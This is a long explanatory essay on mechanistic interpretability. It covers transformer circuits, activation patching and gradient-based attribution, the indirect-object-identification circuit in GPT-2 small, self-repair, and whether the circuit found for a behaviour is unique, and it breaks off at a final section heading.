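# Mechanistic interpretability's assumption of stable circuits, across training and model scale

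## What circuit research assumes

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a trained neural network does by studying its inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025, *Unboxing the Black Box*). The translation takes work because nobody wrote the algorithms. Engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training then adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good. A person can inspect every weight and still have no idea how the network finishes a sentence. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) notes that a language model could be written out in full as a single giant function, but that the formula alone would be useless for explaining what the model does in a given context.

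Explanations in mechanistic interpretability usually take the form of circuits, small parts of a network that researchers think produce a particular behaviour. A typical study finds its circuit in one model, at one point in training, on one kind of input. Applying the finding to the same model after more training, to a new training run or to a model a hundred times larger requires assumptions that go back to the beginnings of the field.

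### How a transformer is built

Most circuit research today concerns transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), each of which adds something to them. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that all the layers use to exchange information and that does no processing itself.

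Each layer holds two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then copies some of the information stored there into the stream of the current token. Elhage and colleagues showed that where a head copies from and what it copies are separable computations, and that the heads in a layer run independently, with their outputs simply added together. MLP blocks, made of many neurons, process each position on its own, and researchers often credit them with transforming features and recalling facts. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the stream after three layers is

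h₃ = h₀ + Attn₁ + MLP₁ + Attn₂ + MLP₂ + Attn₃ + MLP₃

where h₀ is the initial token vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, call this additive view central to mechanistic interpretability, since it lets researchers split a computation into contributions from single components. The split is less clean than the formula looks. Each term takes the sum so far as its input, so removing Attn₁ also changes every term after it.

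The best-known circuit in this setting is the one behind induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, because these heads use the output of a head in an earlier layer.

### The three claims of *Zoom In*

The vocabulary of features and circuits comes from research on image classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied one called InceptionV1 and made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions; weights connect features into circuits; and analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They modelled these on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, and pointed out that Schwann's third was badly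 wrong.

In the first claim, a feature is something like a curve at a certain angle or a floppy ear. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and the simplest case is a single neuron. The evidence for curve detectors was unusually thorough. Olah and colleagues generated images to make the neurons fire as strongly as possible, tested the neurons on synthetic curves, and rotated pictures until one detector stopped firing and the next began. Finally, they set the weights by hand, based on their understanding of the algorithm, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals.

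The word "feature" has two meanings here. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish the vehicle, a neuron or direction inside the model, from the content it represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. The distinction matters when comparing networks because two networks could represent the same content with quite different vehicles.

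Single neurons often don't correspond to single features. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make circuits hard to read because if one neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues saw one way polysemantic neurons can arise in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Cars and dogs rarely appear together, so later layers can still separate the two.

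Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions. This is geometrically possible because a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. The hypothesis is popular, but how far it explains real language models is not fully settled. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has more neurons than it needs, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) calls the theory useful but says it "still isn't that tested".

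If features do overlap in this way, researchers need a tool to pull them apart, and the usual one is the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder E turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z = E(h), and its decoder D rebuilds h from z. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second penalises the total size of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two. Each entry of z then serves as a candidate feature, with its own direction in the original network. The method is built to find sparse, linear features, so its success is only partial evidence that the network itself uses such features.

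The second claim is about how features connect. In InceptionV1, a curve detector takes input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. Detectors of similar orientation excite it through positive weights arranged along the shape of the curve, and detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit it. In language models, the parts of a circuit are more often whole attention heads and MLP blocks. Barez and colleagues distinguish finding the smallest set of components that can reproduce a behaviour on a dataset from tracing how features interact on a single prompt. Researchers call both results circuits, though nothing guarantees that they match.

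Olah and colleagues admitted that their evidence for the third claim, universality, was "anecdotal". They had seen curve detectors and one other low-level feature in several image models, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network. They wrote that a proper test would show that the same features form in many models, and then that the same weights connect them. Finding correlated features would not be enough, since a fur-texture detector correlates well with a dog detector. Six years later Barez and colleagues still list universality among the field's unproven hypotheses, with better support for shared algorithms than for shared internal representations.

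### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Philosophers of science had a theory of mechanisms well before anyone applied it to neural networks. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. Circuit researchers adopted the idea, but *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

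*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes the most careful proposal, defining a valid explanation as one with four properties.

- It is model-level: it concerns the network itself, and leaves out the sampling method, the prompting strategy and any tools around it. This restriction comes from the history of the field more than from philosophy.
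- It is ontic, a notion they trace to Wesley Salmon: the things it mentions really exist in the network, and are not just convenient fictions that help a person predict.
- It is causal-mechanistic, in the tradition of Salmon, James Woodward, and Bechtel and Abrahamsen: it follows an unbroken chain of causes from input to output. A correlation does not qualify, and neither does an appeal to a purpose or a general law.
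- It is falsifiable, as Karl Popper required of scientific theories: it makes predictions that could fail. For circuits, Olah and colleagues had already suggested the test of predicting what will change when someone edits the weights.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also ask for more than matching outputs. They call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" to a model on a data distribution to the extent that the intermediate steps it describes match the model's actual activations, layer by layer. Because this definition is specific to a model and a data distribution, an explanation could have all four properties and be perfectly faithful, yet be true of only one saved copy of one model on one kind of text.

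### The commitments behind a circuit claim

Papers that report circuits seldom state their assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten prominent papers and found none with a section on the assumptions that its causal claims need; six discussed them in part and four not at all. They chose the ten by hand, and one person did the coding. A follow-up on 30 papers also found no such section, but its two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal one. The audit therefore supports little more than the claim that these assumptions often go unstated. They are fairly easy to reconstruct.

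Circuit research first assumes that a behaviour has causes inside the network that a short description can capture. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that generalises has learned regularities in its training data, and that regularities are what make something compressible. The further claim that a person could understand the compressed version is what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They present it as a conjecture and hold that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if it is false. They grant that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics, and in those cases there may be no short description.

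Circuit researchers also assume that a sparse part of the network carries those causes. The circuits that Olah and colleagues studied often had fewer than a dozen features, but even the curve detectors had many smaller weights whose role the researchers did not understand. In a transformer, all components add their outputs to the same residual stream, so a behaviour could in principle depend slightly on nearly every component. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis may find one real causal pathway and miss others that help produce the same behaviour.

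Circuit research also assumes that interventions reveal causes. Decoding information from a network does not show that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where good enough instruments might recover the word from the ripples even though the pond makes no use of it. Woodward's account of causation sets a stricter test: X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Circuit researchers apply this test by deleting a component's contribution (ablation) or replacing it with its value from another input (activation patching). But keeping everything else fixed is hard in a network. According to Lin and Liu, one unstated assumption of patching is that it does not activate dormant parallel circuits.

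Even a clean intervention supports a narrower conclusion than researchers often draw from it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If changing some activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher has shown an effect under the conditions tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will survive a new kind of jailbreak.

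Speaking of "the" circuit also assumes that only one description fits the evidence. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same and can only be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, two accounts of a network can agree on every experiment anyone has run and still differ. In one real case, cited in *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), two research groups studied the same algorithmic task and proposed inconsistent mechanisms for the same model. Williams and colleagues doubt that we should expect a single correct decomposition, since biologists describe one organism at the level of molecules, cells and organs. That is a fair point about levels, but it does not help with two accounts that contradict each other.

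Uniqueness matters for stability because if several different circuits pass the tests in a single model, finding different circuits in two models does not show that the models work differently.

### One model, or models in general

The last assumption is that a description holds beyond the model it came from. Experiments on a single model can settle whether particular heads in it complete a certain kind of sentence. But the claim that transformers trained on text develop induction heads is about a population of models, so testing it requires a sample of models and a standard for deciding when two circuits are the same. Joshi and colleagues treat transfer as a separate question from uniqueness because a researcher could conclusively identify a mechanism in one network and find no trace of it in another.

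Much of the field's strategy depends on the general kind of claim. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, hoping to find patterns that would also apply to larger models. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka likewise suggest that universality, if true, may let researchers apply what they learn from toy models to the most advanced ones. The alternative is to study each large model directly, which takes a lot of work. Olah and colleagues wrote that after thousands of hours studying individual neurons, they had "only scratched the surface" of a single vision model. Automated tools now do some of this work, but Barez and colleagues still count poor scaling among the main limits of mechanistic analysis, because larger models require more compute and researcher time, and the relevant computation may be spread over many components.

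The models also keep changing. Barez and colleagues observe that once developers update a deployed model, earlier evaluation results describe a previous version, and that the mechanism behind a behaviour can change while measured performance stays the same. A circuit diagram can likewise go out of date without anyone noticing.

How much of this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A researcher who wants to give guarantees about next year's models needs a general claim, but one who wants a crude steering tool for a single model, a kind of practical goal that has become more common in the field, may not. Olah and colleagues drew an analogy to biology, where it would make little sense to study cells in general if every species had cells with entirely different parts. If universality holds in its strongest form, they wrote, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of visual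 features and look for its entries in every new model. If universality is mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a handful of socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year". They also allowed for intermediate cases, where some lessons carry over from model to model and researchers have to learn the others from scratch.

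## How a circuit is found and tested

Whether a circuit carries over to another model depends partly on what researchers measured when they found it. The induction circuit is a simple first example because it needs only two attention heads.

Suppose a model has read the tokens A B C A B and has to predict the next one. C is the obvious guess because it followed B earlier. Barez and colleagues describe how two heads produce this prediction in a two-layer model with no MLP blocks. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the residual stream of the token after it, so the stream at C records that B came just before. In the second layer, the induction head at the final B uses this record to attend to C, and copies C to the output. Without the previous-token head, the stream at C would not show that C followed B, and the induction head would find no match.

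Because this mechanism depends on repetition rather than meaning, researchers can test it by feeding the model a random sequence of tokens twice. They then check whether the head attends to the right position and raises the logit of the token there (the raw score the model gives that token before converting scores into probabilities). These heads form abruptly during training. The mechanism gets more complicated in larger models, though Barez and colleagues hold that the principle stays the same.

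### From a task to a score

Researchers studying an unexplained behaviour begin with a task narrow enough for one number to measure success. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their main metric was the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Other tasks suit a difference in probabilities. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) used the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and measured the total probability of endings above 41 minus the total probability of the rest.

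The metric limits which components the circuit can contain. A component that raises both names' logits equally leaves the logit difference unchanged, so it won't appear in the circuit, even if the model would not predict a name without it.

Researchers then pair each clean input with a corrupted one, which has the same form but lacks the information the task needs. Hanna and colleagues changed the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names. Both methods preserve the grammar, so components that only track grammar have the same activations on the clean and corrupted inputs and don't show up as differences.

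Activation patching measures what one component contributes to the difference. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted input and stores its activations, then runs it on the clean input but overwrites the activation of one component, c, with the stored value. Everything downstream recomputes from there. With M as the metric,

effect(c) = M(clean input, with c patched) − M(clean input)

If patching a head lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.5, the head's effect is 2.5 − 3.5 = −1. A negative effect means the head was helping the model reach the right answer, and a positive effect means it was working against it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) uses this order of subtraction, while Barez and colleagues use the reverse, which flips the sign. Researchers average the effect over many pairs of inputs because it can vary a good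 deal between pairs.

The replacement value can also be zero or an average over many inputs. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Wang and colleagues found this noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the activation's average value. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces each activation with its average over the three-name sentences. This removes whatever varies between those sentences, such as which name a head is copying, and keeps what they share, such as the fact that it is copying a name. They also introduced path patching, which scores a single connection, or edge, by changing only what one component passes to another.

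### Approximating the effect with gradients

Exact patching is slow because a model has so many edges. Every component can feed every later one through the residual stream, so even GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 32,491 edges. Méloux and colleagues estimate that patching requires two runs of the model per edge per example, or about 65 million runs for 1,000 examples. A larger model has more edges, and each run takes more computation.

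Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, replaces these runs with a linear estimate. It uses the gradient of the metric, which gives the rate at which the metric changes as each activation changes slightly. For an edge from component u to component v,

effect(u → v) ≈ (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥM

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted inputs, and ∇ᵥM is the gradient with respect to the input of v, taken on the clean run. Two forward passes and one backward pass provide the estimate for every edge at once.

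The estimate fails when the metric is flat around the clean input but changes further away. Suppose the metric equals an activation a until a reaches 1, and stays at 1 after that. If a is 2 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input, patching would lower the metric from 1 to 0, a true effect of −1. But the gradient at a = 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

Hanna and colleagues fixed this by borrowing integrated gradients, a technique for finding which input tokens matter to a prediction. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over m blends of the two inputs:

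effect(u → v) ≈ (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥM(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

Here x and x′ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted inputs. In the toy case with m = 5, a takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.4 and the estimated effect is −2 × 0.4 = −0.8, close to the true −1. Hanna and colleagues also settled on five steps for real models, so the method still needs little compute.

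They compared both methods with exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP circuits. On subject-verb agreement, EAP circuits were useless until they had 1,000 edges. But on IOI, the most studied task, circuits from exact patching soon recovered more than 80% of the model's performance, while both gradient methods levelled off at about 60%.

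Researchers then keep the highest-scoring edges or components, usually ranked by absolute value, because a head that makes the right answer less likely is also part of how the model does the task. Hanna and colleagues then removed any parts left without a path from the input or to the output, and aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the model's edges and at least 85% of its performance. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, instead kept the top-scoring share of components for each of 1,000 examples, then built the task's circuit from those kept in at least a set fraction of the examples, often half.

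### What makes a circuit good

The first test is usually faithfulness, or how well the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. The researcher runs the clean input with corrupted activations everywhere outside the circuit. If the full model scores b on clean inputs and b′ on corrupted ones, and the circuit scores s, then

faithfulness = (s − b′) / (b − b′)

If the full model scores 4 on clean inputs and 0 on corrupted ones, and the circuit scores 3, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75. The same experiment tests sufficiency, which is whether the circuit can produce the behaviour on its own. Some researchers call a circuit faithful only if it is also necessary.

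To test whether a circuit is necessary, researchers ablate it and keep the rest of the model. Barez and colleagues define necessity as the share of performance lost, 1 − M(circuit ablated) / M(full model). A high value can be misleading, because removing any large part of a network does damage. Li and Subramani therefore subtract the damage from ablating a random set of components of the same size, with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. They also look for specificity, which means that ablating a task's circuit should hurt that task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does.

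A circuit is minimal if it has no superfluous parts. This is awkward to test when two heads do the same job, because removing either one changes little. Wang and colleagues got around this by letting a head pass if removing it matters once some other heads in the circuit are already gone. They also asked for completeness, which means that the circuit and the full model should respond alike to the same damage. Writing F(C) and F(M) for the average logit difference of the circuit and the model, they required

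|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

to be small for every set K of heads in the circuit. Checking every K is out of the question for a circuit of any size, so in practice researchers sample.

To compare two circuits with each other, researchers often use the Jaccard index, the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two circuits of 10 heads each share 6 heads, they contain 14 different heads in total. Their Jaccard similarity (J) is therefore 6/14, or about 0.43, even though each circuit shares 60% of its heads with the other. Two sets of 10 heads chosen at random from the 144 in GPT-2 small would share fewer than one head on average.

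The Jaccard index has a weakness in that it counts every component equally. Hanna and colleagues compared GPT-2 small's circuit for naming a country's capital with its circuit for naming the category of a thing, such as "gems" for diamonds. The two circuits' components had a Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. Circuits with moderate overlap can produce either result, partly because a few edges, such as the one from the input to the first MLP block, matter far more than most.

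### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the sentence about Mary and John has 26 attention heads in seven classes. It finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. The table lists the classes roughly in the order they run. The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.

| Class | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
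| Previous-token heads | "went", just after the first "John" | Store the information that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | Attend to "went", using what the previous-token heads stored there, and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition heads | The final "to" | Pick up the signal from the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
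| Name movers | The final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | The final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | The final "to" | Take over the copying if the name movers fail |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They patched each head's direct path to the logits and found three heads that strongly raised the logit difference and two that strongly lowered it. The three that raised it, which they called name movers, gave "Mary" an average of 59% of their attention. To check that these heads copy names in general, they simulated what each would write if it attended entirely to a given name. The name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then asked which heads determine where the name movers attend, found the four S-inhibition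 heads, and continued tracing backwards from those.

The S-inhibition heads mostly pass on a position. When the researchers altered the information about where the repeated name first occurred, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but leaving it in the same place had less than 8% of that effect. In the textbook circuit, an induction head at the second "John" would help predict "went". In IOI, its output works as a pointer back to the first "John", though the paper doesn't establish how. Finding an induction head in a model therefore isn't enough to tell what it does on a given task.

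The full model has an average logit difference of 3.56 and ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. When the researchers mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, the logit difference changed by 0.46, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance. This figure covers only attention, because the researchers left all the MLP blocks running. The model could not do the task when they knocked out every MLP block after the first.

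A smaller circuit, which left out the negative and backup heads and some of the others, came even closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1, and was the better circuit by faithfulness alone. But when the researchers knocked out random sets or whole classes of heads, the smaller circuit lost much more performance than the full model did, while the larger one stayed close to the model. A search for the most damaging sets of heads did find some whose removal made the larger circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, nearly the size of the whole effect. The larger circuit did better on minimality, since each of its heads changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference in a suitable test.

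The explanation also led to the prediction that if the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues put a short sentence about Mary's day between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that both names appeared twice. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. They admit that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing about the circuit.

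### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads copy "Mary" to the output. Eight other heads, the backup name movers, had taken over. The researchers suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favors redundancy.

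Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. The study ablated whole layers while the model completed factual statements, and compared each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted token, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and later layers can change as a result. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of information they need. When an attention layer was ablated, a later one often contributed more, and late MLP blocks that normally lower the leading answer's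 logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the finding to single heads, ordinary text and several model families. The paper measured self-repair after ablating a head as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and ablation sometimes improved the prediction. Previous-token and induction heads did not seem to have such backups, though the evidence was anecdotal.

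Some of this compensation occurs because models rescale the residual stream before producing logits. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this. Another part comes from components that cancel earlier ones. If one head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The negative name movers in the IOI circuit work this way. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a paper on such heads, reports that they normally attend more to "Mary" than to "John", but had almost no preference once the researchers replaced the signal from the name movers. Without that signal, the heads no longer single out the right answer to suppress.

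Self-repair makes some components hard for circuit discovery to find, because a backup may do little until another component stops working. Gong, Lu and colleagues measured this on IOI in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). On their prompts, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. EAP-IG, one of the standard scores they tested, ranked a backup above another head 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their own method did so 94% of the time. It ablates each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already removed, and ranks heads by how much their effect grows. To use it, the researcher must already know which part to remove first.

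The word "backup" suggests a component that switches on in an emergency. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation is there all along. They varied the signal from an important component gradually, using a dose λ that is 1 in normal operation, 0 with the signal removed and −1 with the signal reversed, and measured how much a later component r contributed to the answer. The result was close to a straight line:

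Eᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

A negative slope γᵣ means that r contributes more as the signal weakens. A component that stayed inactive until it was needed would instead give a flat line followed by a jump. In four models judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 later components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fit the pattern, all with negative slopes. Most of the evidence comes from the true-or-false task, so the claim may not hold for self-repair in general. But it fits Gong and colleagues' observation that the backups already contribute in the intact model and contribute more with each name mover removed.

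On either account, a small effect under ablation is weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Rushing and Nanda think this is often a tolerable problem for circuit discovery, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and will stand out even if ablation understates their role. The risk is greater for components near the cutoff, where repair that is stronger for one head than another can exclude the first from the circuit even though both matter equally.

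## Whether a behaviour has only one circuit

Wang and colleagues could choose between their two IOI circuits because the smaller one did worse on completeness. But if several incompatible circuits pass every available test, it is unclear what it would mean for "the" circuit to persist through further training.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would narrow its parameters down to a single set of values. If a measured quantity depends on two unknowns, a and b, only through their sum, then a = 3 and b = 7 will fit exactly as well as a = 4 and b = 6, no matter how much data there is. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether circuits have the same problem, with more than one explanation of a fixed behaviour meeting a fixed standard of validity. Unstable circuit estimates are a separate matter. A later paper by Méloux and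 colleagues points out that they are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) puts the idea formally. It treats an explanation e as a simplified model that answers questions about the network, such as what the output would be if someone set a certain neuron to zero. The error of e is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

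where D measures how far apart two answers are. The task is identifiable if exactly one of the permitted explanations has the lowest error. Uniqueness therefore depends on which questions researchers ask and which explanations they allow, as well as on the network.

The paper's example is a network whose output is on if either of two pathways, A and B, is on. If both pathways copy the input, a circuit through A alone reproduces every output, and so does a circuit through B alone. The two circuits are equally small, so researchers can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one. But if researchers switch off only A in the full network, the output stays on, which refutes the claim that the output depends on A alone. Switching off only B refutes the same claim about B.

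### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues tested two strategies that together cover most circuit research. In "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts compute, roughly as the IOI study did. In "what-then-where", they propose an algorithm and then search the network for it.

To check whether a network runs a proposed algorithm, researchers use interchange interventions, which pair activation patching in the network with a matching change in the algorithm. For example, XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and one way to compute it is "(A or B) and not (A and B)". Suppose a researcher thinks a particular neuron holds the value of "A or B". They patch that neuron's activation from a run on the input (1, 0) into a run on (0, 0). In the algorithm, the same swap sets "A or B" to 1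 and leaves "A and B" at 0, so the output becomes 1. If the researcher is right, the network's output should become 1 too. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Two binary inputs have four settings and so 16 ordered pairs, and matching outputs on 12 of them would be an IIA of 0.75.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. It was small enough for them to test every possible sub-network on its own, and 85 of these circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate that fit its activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that implement it. Each mapping from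 algorithm to network specifies which neurons hold each intermediate value and which activations count as 0 and as 1. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 mappings with an IIA of 1, not counting those that a broader mapping already covered. Both algorithms had such mappings.

These totals probably overstate the disagreement. The paper lists 24 interpretations of one circuit in a similar network, but many differ only in name. In some, for example, two neurons in the first hidden layer compute "not both" and "neither". Whenever "neither" is true, "not both" is also true, so labelling a later neuron "either of these" gives it the same values as labelling it "the first of these". Merging interpretations that give every neuron the same value on all four inputs reduces the 24 to six. These six do conflict, because the same neuron computes "not both" in some and "neither" in others, depending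 on the threshold used to separate 0 from 1.

The researchers then trained many more networks, with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. From the narrowest networks to the widest, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. The circuit-first counts are lower bounds, since the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect minimal mapping. Training the networks more thoroughly did little to reduce the number of explanations. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations.

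Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer circuits. With three neurons per layer, the number of circuits fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then levelled off. The researchers had expected this because a network that computes more gates should use its activations more efficiently, which leaves less room for alternative circuits.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using images from the MNIST dataset. It narrowed to three neurons per layer near the end, and they found 3,209 valid circuits in that last part. They could not search the larger first part. But any valid circuit there could continue into each of the 3,209, so the whole network has either no valid circuits or at least that many. However, the part they searched was again about as small as the XOR network.

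### From toy networks to language models

The toy results show that the standards tested don't guarantee a unique circuit, since a single counterexample is enough to prove that. They can't show how many circuits a language model has for a given task, or how much those circuits differ. Language models are far wider than the toy networks, which should mean more explanations, but they also learn many more tasks at once, which should mean fewer. The experiments don't show which effect is larger. The standards also differ somewhat, because a toy circuit ran alone and only had to get a yes-or-no output right, whereas a circuit in a language model usually runs alongside activations from corrupted inputs and has to match a difference in logits. Checking every possible circuit is also impossible in GPT-2 small, whose 32,491 edges form 2³²⁴⁹¹ subsets. Méloux and colleagues reply that if the problem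 does disappear at scale, someone needs to show why.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for different circuits that perform the same task. They trained an algorithm to pick a sparse set of GPT-2's edges that could do the task with every other edge set to zero, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing edges. On IOI this gave two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both ranked the right name first every time. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either circuit, while random sets of those sizes would share about 46. After 20 searches, only 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared in any circuit appeared in all of them. Other standard tasks gave similar results. Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many valid ways to produce the behaviour, and that the alternatives are active in normal operation rather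 than being backups.

The last point is hard to establish by running circuits in isolation, because the full model never operates with nearly all its edges at zero. Chen and colleagues looked for edges that their IOI circuits had in common and arrived at a circuit with only three, which run from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output. This circuit gets 86.7% of examples right. Its attention head is one of the two negative name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit, which normally lower the right answer's logit. With no connected components to direct its attention, the head may succeed just by suppressing the name that appears twice. If so, the three-edge circuit performs the task but is weak evidence of how GPT-2 performs it.

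In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters that correctly answer "Scar" when asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz left the rest of the model running but replaced the activations of 12 chosen neurons with those from a run on an easier question, who the main character is. The answer changed to "Simba". Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all, on this and other two-step questions.

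In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group of neurons changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so alone. This was true of 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident in its answer, but only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. The study is small, and Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data. It also shows only which neurons can change an answer, not which ones produce it. Still, it suggests that whether a circuit appears unique depends partly on how close the model already was to answering differently.

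### Whether an explanation has to be unique

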